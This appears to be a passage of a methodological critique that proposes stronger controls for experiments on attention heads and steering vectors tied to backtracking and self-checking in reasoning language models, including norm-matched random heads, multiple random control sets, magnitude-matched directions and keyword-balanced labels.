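The most useful addition to Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be the harder comparison with random heads from the same layers. For each of the 24 chosen heads, one would pick another and match the two by how much the edit changes the residual stream:

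$$\lVert W_O(z' - z) \rVert .$$

Matching heads by the length of $z$ alone isn't enough, because $W_O$ may strengthen one head's output and weaken another's. Matching would be easier with 24 selected heads than with CREST's default of about 128, because selecting that many may leave too few unselected heads in the later layers.

One comparison set isn't enough either. The chance that the chosen heads would have a larger effect than all of 19 random sets by luck is 1 in 20. With five random sets, it is 1 in 6. Running 20 sets on 100 problems would produce 2,000 solutions, or about 11 million tokens at the average length that Zhang and colleagues report for the unsteered 1.5B model on MATH-500. At the speed implied by Huang and colleagues' timings for the larger 7B model, this would take about an hour and a half, so computing time doesn't explain why this control is missing.

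A random direction is a fair control only if the intervention moves the hidden state as far along it as along the direction being tested. In a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions, a hidden state of length 100 typically has a component of only about 2.6 along a random direction. If its component along the backtracking direction is 20, ablating that direction moves the state by 20, while ablating the random one moves it by about 2.6. The control should therefore move the state by 20 as well. When comparing layers, the steering strength should be a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, because the same raw strength disturbs a layer much more when its hidden states are short. *How Far Can You Steer?* scales its comparisons for this reason.

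Some control directions should also be meaningful rather than random. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded selectively to the task vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. Tests using only random noise as a control could have missed this. For steering backtracking, Ward and colleagues' vectors for deduction and for restating the task would be good controls to include.

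Finally, the labels should separate checking from its usual vocabulary. An experimenter could collect equal numbers of four kinds of step:

| | With a keyword | Without a keyword |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks a result | "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so that was right." | "7 × 8 is 56, which agrees with the line above." |
| Doesn't check | "Wait, there's also a 5 to use." | "Next, add the 5." |

A probe that detected only keywords would be 50% accurate at finding checks in this sample. In simple arithmetic, a program could identify many checks by looking for steps that recalculate an earlier result. For other problems, people would have to label at least a sample, because a language model judge may also rely on words such as "Wait".

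The same four groups would make steering results easier to interpret. An edit that suppresses verification should reduce checking steps both with and without the keyword. If the edit suppresses only the word, keyword steps should become less frequent whether or not they check anything, and the model should continue checking using different words.
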